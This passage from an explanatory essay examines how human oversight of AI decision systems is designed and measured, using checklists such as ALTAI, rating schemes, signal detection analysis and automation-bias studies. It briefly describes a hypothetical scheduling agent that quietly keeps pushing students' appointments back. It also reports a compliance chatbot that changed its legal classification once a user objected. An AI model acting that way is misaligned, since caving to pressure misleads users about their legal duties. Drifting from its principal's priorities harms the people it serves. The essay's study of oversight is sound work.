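In Durham, no decision could go ahead without an officer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* distinguishes two causal roles a human can have, to explain why such a position may offer less protection than it seems to. A human is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and corrective if the process runs by default but they can stop or change it.

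The ride-hailing company could use either arrangement. If the reviewer acts as a gate, they have to approve all 60 closures, which leaves four minutes for each in a four-hour shift. If the reviewer acts as a switch, closures take effect automatically unless the reviewer vetoes them within a day. The reviewer could then spend 24 minutes on each of the ten most doubtful cases. The reviewer's work is very different in the two arrangements, even though approval and a time-limited veto are neighbouring levels on a scale of automation.

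The switch may protect drivers better because constant approval easily becomes routine. Someone who has to act for the process to continue is part of it and under pressure to keep it moving, while a corrective overseer can keep more distance. But this position achieves nothing by itself, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* also requires an overseer to be systematically prepared to monitor the process and intervene so as to reduce risks substantially.

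There is a strong argument for the gate, though. If the reviewer is ill, a gate keeps all 60 accounts open, while a switch lets the software close them all. The switch also depends on the reviewer finding the right ten cases. If the software is confidently wrong about drivers with a new phone, their cases will not look doubtful, and the reviewer may never open them. A gate with plenty of time for each case seems safer when decisions do serious harm and are rare enough to examine properly. The switch makes more sense when there are too many decisions to review each one.

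*Constitutive vs. Corrective* applies the distinction to EU law. As worded, Article 22 of the GDPR applies depending on whether a human was part of the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which may protect people better. The difference is smaller in practice, because the Amsterdam court considered what Uber's staff contributed, not just whether they were present.

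Johann Laux, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, proposed an earlier version of the distinction in 2023. In his terms, first-degree overseers can influence the initial decision, as a judge does when using a risk score. Second-degree overseers step in afterwards, for example by checking logs or hearing complaints. Both may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, so Laux recommends designing their roles on the assumption that they might fail. For example, they might have to justify their decisions, make them jointly with others, and serve for limited periods.

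One person can hold both roles, and a small organisation may have no alternative. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* suggests adding another layer in that case. The ride-hailing reviewer could keep approving closures while someone in another department looked for patterns across months of them. That second person also needs some independence from the software. A doctor who has worked for years with a system that warns of deteriorating patients may start to recognise danger the way the system does, and then overlook the same patients it overlooks.

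Many people can take part in a process without any of them being able to correct it, as happened when Ofqual, England's exams regulator, issued grades in 2020. Because the exams were cancelled during the pandemic, teachers estimated their students' grades and ranked them. An algorithm then adjusted the grades using each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the EDPS notes that disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

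Ofqual said its grading process was not automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff took part. The teachers were constitutive, since the algorithm could not rank a school's students without them. But a teacher who knew that a student deserved an A could not stop the algorithm from awarding a C. The number of people involved would therefore have been a very misleading measure of oversight.

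After several days of protests, the government let students keep their teachers' grades where these were higher. The share of A-level grades at A or above then rose from about a quarter the year before to well over a third. The change helped students whom the algorithm had marked down unfairly, but it made grades less informative for employers comparing applicants from different years. People could therefore disagree about whether human intervention improved the outcome, even with all the results available.

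### Oversight before an AI agent acts

In the grades case, there was time to review results before students received them, but AI agents often leave no time for such review. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research-group leader whose agent answers messages, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. At 40 an hour, the agent would handle 320 items in an eight-hour day. Reviewing each for a minute would take her more than five hours, so she might as well answer most of the messages herself.

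She could look only at weekly summaries, but these may hide the problem until it is too late. Suppose the agent gives senior professors the earliest appointments and moves her students back a few days each time. Each change is reasonable on its own, so none looks like a mistake, but after three months some students have barely seen her.

Baum and colleagues propose that she do part of her oversight before the agent starts, by writing a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints and values, along with the conditions under which the agent must refer something to her. For example, she could require it to protect unpublished results, give students an appointment within a week and pass on every message from a journalist. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, and revises the agenda. The proposal supplements intervention while the agent is running, since the agenda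 specifies when the agent has to stop and ask.

This goes further than giving the agent a list of tasks. A human secretary gradually learns what the leader cares about by working in the group and asking questions. Baum and colleagues argue that the leader can't rely on an AI agent to learn these broader commitments the same way, so she has to make them explicit. An agent could follow every immediate instruction and still damage the group's reputation, much as a self-driving car could obey every traffic signal while rushing a passenger who wanted a calm and safe trip.

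*Constitutive vs. Corrective* counts setting a system's constraints as oversight, rather than just good design, only if the human can inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the constraints. By this standard, an engineer who sets an emergency brake's sensitivity once and never returns to it is a designer, while someone who checks the brake's performance every month and adjusts it can be an overseer, even though nobody can intervene while the brake acts. This standard is stricter than the design half of human-on-the-loop in the 2019 guidelines.

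The leader now needs her epistemic access before anything has happened, so she has to anticipate which situations will matter or notice them early enough in the logs. She also depends on the agent to recognise when it should ask her. The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will hand over unusual cases, because they often cannot detect them. A simple rule, such as forwarding every message from a newspaper's address, is more reliable but misses a journalist who writes from a private account.

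Baum and colleagues would hold the leader answerable for what the agent does even if she is not at fault, because she could have taken precautions. She would then have to explain a leak to a collaborator, but she could not undo it. It would therefore be sensible to require her approval for actions that she cannot reverse, including sending anything confidential. She could also test the agenda before relying on it, by sending the agent 50 messages that ask for unpublished results in different ways and counting how many it refers to her.

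## Question lists and rating schemes

An organisation that wants to check its human oversight usually starts with a list of questions. The 2019 guidelines came with one, and data protection authorities have since published longer ones. Rating schemes turn the answers into grades. A useful test of each tool is whether a bad oversight arrangement could get a good result.

### From the pilot list to ALTAI

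The 2019 list had two main questions on human oversight. The first was whether the organisation had considered the appropriate level of human control. As follow-ups, the expert group asked who the "human in control" was and when or with what tools that person could intervene. The second question applied only to self-learning or autonomous systems and covered a stop button and ways of noticing that something had gone wrong.

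Over 300 organisations had expressed interest in trying the list before the pilot began, according to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019). The group interviewed companies and issued separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical people. On the website for the revised list, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group says that people who gave feedback asked for improvements in feasibility, content, structure, and the list's relation to existing rules. It therefore shortened the list, removed overlaps, separated legal obligations from recommendations, and used fewer adjectives that people could interpret differently.

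The result was *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, published on 17 July 2020. Its oversight questions are better because they cover training, and because the questions about detecting problems and stopping the system now apply to every system.

But the group also dropped the question about who is in control and when they can intervene. This was probably the most useful question on the old list, because an organisation could not simply answer "yes". It had to say who could intervene and when, and a reader could then ask whether that person had enough time. In ALTAI, the organisation instead ticks whether it has a human-in-the-loop, a human-on-the-loop or a human-in-command.

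The European Commission reports that the pilot also showed where the list needed tailoring to particular contexts. ALTAI is still one general list, but organisations may use the parts that suit them and add their own.

### Five good answers from the benefits office

The benefits office, where a caseworker has four minutes for each of 200 recommended refusals a month and reversed four of them, could answer ALTAI's oversight questions like this:

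- Type of oversight: human-in-the-loop, because the caseworker can reverse any refusal before the letter goes out, and human-in-command, because management decides whether to use the system.
- Have the overseers had specific training in oversight? Yes, the caseworker attended a half-day course.
- Are there mechanisms to detect and respond to adverse effects? Yes, an analyst checks the refusal rate every month and claimants can complain.
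- Is there a stop button or a procedure to abort safely? Yes, the office can switch the system off and decide claims by hand.
- Are there specific measures for a self-learning or autonomous system? Yes, a manager approves every update before it takes effect.

If 30 of the recommendations were wrong, the caseworker missed at least 26 wrongful refusals. All five answers could still be true, and none of the questions would have revealed these errors.

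ALTAI comes closest to the problem in its questions on human autonomy, which cover whether users might rely on the system too much and whether the organisation has procedures to prevent this. A warning on a training slide could count as such a procedure. The questions on technical safety are stricter, covering whether the organisation has defined risk metrics and continuously measures risks. A thorough team could treat an overloaded caseworker as one of those risks, but the oversight questions do not prompt the team to do so.

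The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements, so it would be unfair to judge the list as a failed test. ALTAI's best feature is probably the group's recommendation that a mixed team fill in the list, including front-line staff who use the system. When the manager ticks "human-in-the-loop", a caseworker on the team can mention the four minutes, though this is harder if the manager chose that number.

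The online version of ALTAI produces a chart of how far an AI system adheres to each requirement, which makes the result look more solid than it is. In *How to complete ALTAI*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI explains that the chart is based on the organisation's own assessment and serves only to identify areas for improvement. Someone who sees the chart in a sales presentation may not know that.

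### What trials of ALTAI found

In 2021 Markus Borg and colleagues published a trial of ALTAI on a driver-assistance system still in development. They found most of the list applicable, but thought the developers could disregard some questions on human agency and transparency. They also concluded that a component supplier cannot by itself answer the larger questions about society and the environment. They recommended versions of the list for different stages of a system's life, adaptations to particular domains, and less repetition.

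The first two recommendations matter for oversight. While a driver-assistance system is in development, its developers can only describe how a driver is supposed to supervise it. After launch, they can find out whether drivers supervise it that way. If the questions are the same at both stages, a good plan for supervision can get the same answers as good supervision.

Other users had similar difficulties. AI4Europe's *ALTAI assessment tailoring approach* reports that small companies, and even large ones, often find ALTAI hard to put into practice. A working group from six research projects therefore developed a way to tailor it by sector, with extra descriptions, tools and practical examples. These should make the questions easier to answer, but a sector would also have to agree on standards, such as a minimum time for reviewing a medical claim, to make poor answers easier to recognise.

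### The Dutch tool: questions without a "yes"

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wrote its tool for the narrower purpose of helping organisations involve people enough that a decision is not solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. The authority consulted on a draft until April 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) dates the final version to 23 July. Respondents, who included public bodies, companies and academics, suggested extra questions, according to the authority's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025).

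Both versions cover the same four areas. The draft illustrates them with questions and small cases:

- Human: can assessors, as the authority calls the people who review outputs, consider facts that the algorithm lacks? An algorithm might flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late, while a person would notice the dentist appointment.
- Technology and design: what do assessors see first, and could it sway them? A red risk score can suggest fraud before anyone has opened the file.
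- Process: how much time do assessors have, how often do they overrule the algorithm, and do they suffer for it? In one example, a manager sees that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct the system.
- Governance: did assessors help to design the process, and does the organisation test whether their intervention is meaningful?

Many of these questions begin with "how" or "what", which makes them harder to satisfy with a formality. The benefits office would have to write "four minutes" and then explain how this fits the nature of the decision. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also suggests going through the process several times with the assessors to estimate how long they typically take. If an unhurried caseworker needed 25 minutes for a typical file, the office would struggle to justify allowing only four minutes.

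The authority does not set a minimum time because it thinks the right amount depends on the context. It states in the draft that the document is not a checklist. Digital Policy Alert uses the words "requires" and "mandates" in its summary of the final version, but in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens presents it as practical help.

The authority suggests counting how often assessors reject the algorithm's output, as a starting point for further investigation. It also warns that monitoring can discourage people from questioning the algorithm. In the Polish job centres, a handbook told advisers that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". The advisers seldom made corrections. Counting overrides may therefore reduce their number, unless the organisation convinces its staff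 that corrections won't be held against them.

Good records can matter as much as good oversight. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, raised concerns about how the Dutch tax office, the Belastingdienst, selects people for checks. According to the tax office's summary, the authority was concerned, among other things, that a person was not always meaningfully involved after the automated selection, or that the tax office could not yet show that one was. The authority urgently asked for a plan, by 1 December 2025, to test these selection tools against the law. Some staff may have reviewed their cases conscientiously, but the authority could not know without evidence. Working through a list of questions beforehand would at least have shown the tax office which evidence was missing.

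### The EDPS checklist: documents and performance

The EDPS checklist of May 2026 has roughly 40 items. An institution can tick most of them by producing a document or showing that an arrangement exists. About ten concern what overseers do, though the count depends on how borderline items such as usability tests are classified.

| Kind | Item | What a tick shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
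| Document | Written roles and escalation procedures | The procedures exist | Whether staff follow them |
| Document | Training on automation bias | The course covers it | Whether trained staff resist it |
| Arrangement | A right to halt the system without reprisal | Operators have the right on paper | Whether anyone would dare to use it |
| Arrangement | A maximum workload per shift | There is a maximum | Whether it leaves enough time |
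| Performance | Agreement rates between operators | The institution records them | Which operator was right |
| Performance | Periodic decisions without the system | The institution runs the exercise | How good the decisions were |
| Performance | Accuracy and speed on planted anomalies | The institution records both | How many anomalies operators caught |
| Performance | Audits of sampled decision logs | Someone checks a sample | How many errors are acceptable |

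The performance items are much more informative than ALTAI's oversight questions, because an institution that does these things will have figures to discuss. The items still need a required level, such as "operators catch at least nine in ten planted anomalies".

Some figures are also hard to interpret. The EDPS says a system should not go into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. A high override rate could therefore mean that the overseers are doing well and the system is bad.

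One of the better items is the EDPS's recommendation that the sampled logs include both positive and negative outcomes. The benefits caseworker sees only recommended refusals, so even a perfect review of the 200 refusals would miss claims that the system wrongly approved or approved for the wrong amount.

The British regulator, the ICO, seems to treat performance tests as optional. Its *Human review* lists logging reviewers' decisions and testing the process on a sample among the ways to meet the ICO's expectations. It lists mystery shopping, in which someone deliberately supplies misleading information to see whether the reviewer objects, under "options to consider".

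### How a rating scheme works

In 2020 the AI Ethics Impact Group, the German group that had complained about unverifiable principles, proposed a way to turn values into grades. Its model has four levels, which are easiest to follow using transparency as an example.

- A value is something people want to protect, such as transparency.
- A criterion is a condition for respecting the value, such as openness about where a system's data comes from.
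- An indicator is a question that shows how far the system meets the criterion, such as whether the developer has documented the origin of the data.
- Observables are the possible answers to that question in order of quality, from complete logs of all the data down to no records at all.

The group's "criterion" specifies what to examine, but a full assessment criterion would also specify what level suffices and what evidence counts. The observables come closer to setting a level. An assessor finds the observable that matches the facts for each indicator, then combines the results into a grade for the value. The group suggested displaying the grades from A to G, like the energy label on a fridge.

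The group's six values are transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. Human oversight is not among them, nor is it among the five values in VDE SPEC 90012, a 2022 specification that applies the model to AI products. Manufacturers can use the specification to describe in a standard form how trustworthy a product is, but it sets no minimum grade, so a buyer or regulator has to decide whether a grade such as C is good enough.

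Someone could still use the model for human oversight. Suppose a ministry designs a scale from A to D and applies it to the benefits office, with invented thresholds.

| Indicator | What earns an A | The benefits office | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can the overseer reverse a refusal? | Always before it takes effect | Always before it takes effect | A |
| Has the overseer had training? | Yes, in oversight of this system | Yes, in oversight of this system | A |
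| How much time is there per case? | At least ten minutes | Four minutes | B |
| What share of wrong refusals does the overseer correct? | At least 90% | 4 of 30, or 13% | D |

If an A is worth three points, a B two, a C one and a D nothing, the office averages two points, which makes a B. If the ministry counts error correction as half of the total, the score falls to 1.3 and the office gets a C. If the weakest indicator determines the grade, the office gets a D. The facts are the same each time, so the grade depends heavily on how the ministry combines the indicators.

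The ministry made other choices before that. Four minutes earns a B because someone set the lower limit for a B at three minutes, and with a limit of five it would have earned a C. The count of 30 wrong recommendations also involves judgement. Another expert might think ten of the disputed medical claims could have gone either way, in which case the caseworker would have corrected four of 20.

These choices don't make the scheme arbitrary. An inspector without a scale would have to make them too, and the ministry makes them once, in public, before it knows which offices will benefit. A charity for claimants could read the scale and object that no amount of training should make up for missing 26 wrongful refusals. The charity would be right, and the ministry could fix the problem by capping an office's overall grade at D if it gets a D for correcting errors.

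### Human control in assessment catalogues

Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, gives human control more prominence by making "autonomy and control" one of six dimensions in its 2021 assessment catalogue, alongside fairness, transparency, reliability, security and data protection. For each dimension, an organisation using the catalogue first rates the potential harm as low, medium or high. If it can justify a low rating, it need not examine that dimension in detail. Otherwise it analyses the risks, sets targets, documents its measures, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

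The questions under autonomy and control include how people and the system divide the work, and whether users know enough to intervene. The benefits office would have to state beforehand what its caseworker should achieve. If the target was to correct 90% of wrong refusals, an assessor could find that the office had missed it. The office could set a target of 10% and pass, but it would have to justify that target in writing, and an assessor is unlikely to be convinced.

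AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary testing scheme, covers 11 principles, including human agency and oversight. It uses software to test fairness, explainability and robustness. For human oversight, a company answers questions about its processes and cites documents as evidence. The scheme doesn't set ethical standards that a system has to meet. Its operators ran a pilot with more than 30 companies in 2025 that also focused on technical testing, this time of generative AI applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*.

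The same division appears in research on the EU's AI Act. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists ways to verify the Act's requirements and sorts them into controls, which examine processes and documentation, and tests, which produce empirical evidence. All seven methods for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time, whereas five of the seven methods for robustness and safety are tests.

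One likely reason is that Buscemi and colleagues define testing as an evaluation of how the *system* behaves. An engineer can test a system on a thousand distorted images overnight, but an overseer has to be tested at work, which is more expensive and more awkward. The planted anomalies on the EDPS checklist show that it is possible.

### Compliance checkers

Online compliance checkers are meant to give a quicker answer. A user describes an AI system, usually through a questionnaire, and gets a report on what the AI Act requires. The most popular one had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 such tools and examined 12 in detail.

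Ten of the 12 tools cover the rules on which systems are high-risk, but only five cover the Act's article on human oversight. None of the six tools with a branching questionnaire, including the European Commission's, covers that article. If the benefits office used one of these six, it might learn that its system is high-risk and that some duties follow, but not whether its caseworker's four minutes are a problem.

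The reports are also less definite than a user might hope. Tao and colleagues tested the eight questionnaire tools on six scenarios, including CV-screening software. In the average report, about 65% of sentences contained a word such as "may" or "likely". Some of this caution is justified, because how the law applies often depends on facts that the tool does not have. But the reports often failed to name the missing fact and explain how it would change the answer. Of the 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", only 52 gave the user an instruction. Most of the others stated a duty without explaining how to fulfil it.

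None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. One tool, a chatbot, wrongly classified a system as prohibited. With a newer underlying language model, it correctly classified the same system as high-risk. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its classification after the user objected. A company could therefore keep rephrasing the description of its system until it gets a classification it prefers.

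Tao and colleagues warn that the tools can create a "false sense of compliance" and consider them suitable only for early orientation. This seems fair, although several of the tools are presented as nothing more than that. A tool presented only as a way to classify risk has done its job when it returns "high-risk". The danger is that a busy manager treats that result as compliance and never gets to the part about oversight.

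### What lists are good for

Question lists take little time or money to use, which matters when the alternative is often no assessment at all. A small benefits office could go through ALTAI's oversight questions in an afternoon, while an outside audit might cost more than a caseworker's monthly salary. A list can also draw attention to problems that nobody was looking for. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports on a trial of an AI assessment framework in Australian government agencies. In more than half of the survey responses, participants said the framework helped them manage risks that existing processes would have missed. These responses are users' opinions and don't measure how much harm was prevented. Participants also found it hard to rate the risks.

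A list can also help to collect evidence. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at a bank to develop guiding questions for recruitment systems. They want the questions to encourage critical reflection and help developers gather what they need to show compliance. But they also found that a developer who builds on another company's language model may be unable to get the necessary technical information. A list can't do much about information that another company keeps secret, but it can help the developer notice the gap before the system goes into use, while there is still time to choose another supplier.

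Lists are harder to defend as a way to compare organisations. Two offices can compare their results only if they answered the same questions and meant the same thing by "yes". ALTAI lets each organisation select and add questions, which makes it more relevant to each one but less useful for comparison. The rating scale in the ministry example would allow comparison, but someone would have to recheck every office's claims.

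Even a good list can do harm if it makes a bad arrangement look respectable. The benefits office, for example, could show its five answers to a journalist who asks about wrongful refusals. To guard against this, the office could have the caseworker and the manager fill in the list separately. If the manager writes that there is enough time for each claim and the caseworker disagrees, the office knows what to examine next.

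## Measuring whether overseers catch errors

If the manager of the benefits office thinks four minutes per claim is enough and the caseworker disagrees, the office can test who is right. It can mix claims that it knows the system got wrong with ordinary ones and count how many of the mistakes the caseworker corrects. This takes more work than answering a list of questions, but the result depends much less on how people choose to answer.

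### Between a checklist and an experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes assessments ranging from checklists to experiments. Checklists are quick but have the same weaknesses as the question lists above. They can also grow indefinitely, because someone can always add an item about the overseer's skills or the length of a shift.

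In an experiment, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, step in when necessary and correct the decisions that need correcting. Researchers can also compare designs, for example by showing only half of a group of caseworkers an explanation with each recommendation.

Measuring whether overseers catch errors is expensive. The organisation needs people who know how to run studies, such as psychologists, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion. Results may not apply to other settings, since someone watching a self-driving car has to stay alert for hours, while someone checking credit decisions may need training in ethical reasoning. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, for example whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff.

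Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give clear enough results. But nobody would have ordered an experiment at the benefits office, because its five answers to the ALTAI questions were clear, true and good. It seems better to decide whether to run an experiment based on how much harm an error does, or to test some offices at random.

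### What the override rate hides

Suppose in another month the system again recommends 200 refusals, and 40 of them are wrong. The caseworker overturns six refusals, four of them wrong and two right. The office knows this because an experienced colleague decided all 200 claims again without seeing the recommendations. At 25 minutes per claim, that took about 83 hours, compared with 13 for the caseworker's review.

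Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyse such results. Psychologists use it to study how well people pick out a signal, such as a quiet tone, from noise. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to overseers, treating the system's errors as the signal. Every claim then falls into one of four groups.

| | Caseworker overturns the refusal | Caseworker confirms the refusal | Total |
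|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal was wrong | 4 hits | 36 misses | 40 |
| Refusal was right | 2 false alarms | 158 correct confirmations | 160 |

The hit rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%, and the false-alarm rate is 2 out of 160, or 1.25%. Both rates are necessary because a caseworker could get a perfect hit rate by overturning every refusal without reading the claims.

The theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, which is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones:

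d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes −1.28 and 1.25% becomes −2.24. The caseworker's d' is therefore −1.28 − (−2.24), or about 0.96. A d' of zero means that the overseer can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Someone who overturned 84% of the wrong refusals and 16% of the right ones would have a d' of about 2.

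The office's override rate is 6 out of 200, or 3%. Three very different caseworkers could have produced it.

| Refusals overturned | Override rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 0 right | 3% | 15% | 0% | About 1.7 |
| 4 wrong, 2 right | 3% | 10% | 1.25% | 0.96 |
| 1 wrong, 5 right | 3% | 2.5% | 3.1% | About −0.1 |

(A rate of exactly zero has no z value, so the first row uses a common correction that counts half a false alarm.)

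The third caseworker does slightly worse than chance and makes the decisions worse overall, but an auditor who saw only the override rate could not tell the three apart. Real audits have the same problem. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. As with the caseworker who confirmed 98% of refusals, that figure alone doesn't show how many errors the officers caught.

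Overall accuracy can be misleading too. The system alone got 160 of the 200 claims right, or 80%. The caseworker corrected four errors and introduced two, which raised accuracy to 81%. The office could truthfully report that the caseworker and the system together are more accurate than the system alone, even though the caseworker missed 36 of the system's 40 errors.

### Spotting errors and being willing to object

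An overseer can miss errors because they look no different from correct outputs, or because they look suspicious but not suspicious enough to report. Langer and colleagues therefore separate sensitivity, the ability to tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence for it.

One can picture each refusal as giving the caseworker a feeling of suspicion. Wrong refusals seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The caseworker overturns a refusal when the suspicion passes some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and response bias is the position of the threshold. A common measure of the bias is

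c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here c is about 1.76, so the caseworker's threshold is about 1.76 standard deviations above the neutral point. This means the caseworker objects only when a refusal looks very wrong.

The office could try to lower this threshold, for example by promising that nobody will get into trouble for overturning a refusal. If sensitivity stayed at 0.96, the results would change roughly like this:

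| Caseworker's threshold | Wrong refusals overturned (of 40) | Right refusals overturned (of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 4 | 2 |
| Lower | 20 | 27 |
| Neutral | 27 | 50 |

With a neutral threshold, 23 more eligible people would get their benefits, and the office would pay about 48 more people who don't qualify. As with the ride-hailing drivers, whether that is worth it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The office can use signal detection theory to see this trade-off, but not to decide whether to accept it.

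To catch more errors without more false alarms, the office has to raise the caseworker's sensitivity. With a d' of 2 and the same false-alarm rate, the caseworker would overturn about 16 of the 40 wrong refusals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists things that can stop an overseer from detecting the relevant cues, including a badly designed interface, too little time to see the information, and a lack of attention, motivation or training. If the office responds to these problems by telling the caseworker to overturn refusals more readily, it will mostly get more false alarms.

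The calculation assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong refusals. This may not be true, so an assessor should report the two rates as well as d'.

### How many errors a test needs

Forty errors are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. If the caseworker catches four of them, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 4% to 23%. Even if the false-alarm rate were known exactly, d' could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5. Narrowing the interval to between 7% and 13% would take about 400 errors, or ten months at 40 a month.

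However, that much precision isn't always necessary. If the office's target is a hit rate of 90%, the caseworker has clearly missed it, because even 23% is far below the target. Showing that someone has met a target is much harder. The invented criterion near the start required the hiring manager to correct at least eight of ten deliberately low scores. A manager who corrects exactly eight could have a true hit rate anywhere between about 49% and 94%. A small test can therefore expose a very bad overseer, but passing it is weak evidence that an overseer is good.

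Evaluators can plant errors to get enough of them without deciding every claim twice. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. The software inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. The unpredictability also helps screeners stay alert, since attention tends to fade when real threats are rare.

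The benefits office could invent claimants, with payslips and letters, and add a few of their claims to the caseworker's pile each week. Forty invented claims at four minutes each would take the caseworker less than three hours. Some of the invented refusals would have to be correct, so that the office could reliably measure how often the caseworker mistakes a correct refusal for an error.

Planted errors only test whether caseworkers catch the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. If the office always plants a wrong income figure, it won't learn whether the caseworker would notice a misread medical letter. The office should therefore still re-decide a sample of real claims, because it may find kinds of errors that nobody expected.

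Researchers also have to define what counts as catching an error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors assessed breast images, sometimes with a wrong suggestion from an AI system. The researchers grouped the five categories of a standard scale into benign, intermediate and malignant, so a trainee who chose 4 instead of 5 still counted as correct. They recorded automation bias when a trainee's answer matched the wrong suggestion. This rule is practical, but a match doesn't prove that the suggestion caused the mistake, because the trainee might have made the same mistake alone.

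### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medical imaging provides some of the clearest experiments, because later tests usually establish who had cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

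| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The right-hand column is close to a hit rate, since a radiologist who gave the correct rating had rejected a wrong suggestion. Even very experienced radiologists did this less than half the time. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because it combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of the help that right suggestions probably gave.

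AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later eye-tracking study that gives a clue about how this happens. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Encouraging people to speak up won't help much if they don't look at the relevant part of the image.

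Experience may help overseers catch errors more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63% among the very experienced. Each of these figures comes from only 30 readings, so I wouldn't conclude that experts are immune. False alarms may also be easier to catch than omissions, because the mark shows the reader where to look.

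None of this means that AI makes radiologists worse overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 participants in which AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and the number of cancers that appeared between screenings did not rise.

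For a woman deciding whether to attend screening, this trial is more informative than the experiments with wrong suggestions, because it measures what happens to patients. But it doesn't measure how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists catch, which a hospital would also want to know in case the AI performs worse on a new scanner or a different population.

People can also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, now an old model. Those with access scored 76% and those without 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors seem either to have often rejected correct advice, which signal detection theory would count as false alarms, or to have used the model too little.

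The earlier finding that humans and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone comes from a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The finding is consistent with both problems, so a hospital or a benefits office can't use it to determine which problem it has.

### Overseers and discriminatory recommendations

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran a much larger experiment on discrimination, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The participants were 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

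The applicants were real people. Earlier, 528 members of the public had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or returned more money. They worked in one of three conditions:

- 460 chose without AI.
- 474 got recommendations from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality.
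- 477 got recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, even though the researchers had told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared but the bias over nationality remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians instead. Their own preferences influenced their choices in all three conditions.

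The overseers often overrode the AI. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they would look highly independent if judged by their override rate. But they rejected discriminatory recommendations no more often than fair ones, which suggests that they had very little sensitivity to this kind of error. This is the opposite of the benefits caseworker's pattern and would need a different remedy.

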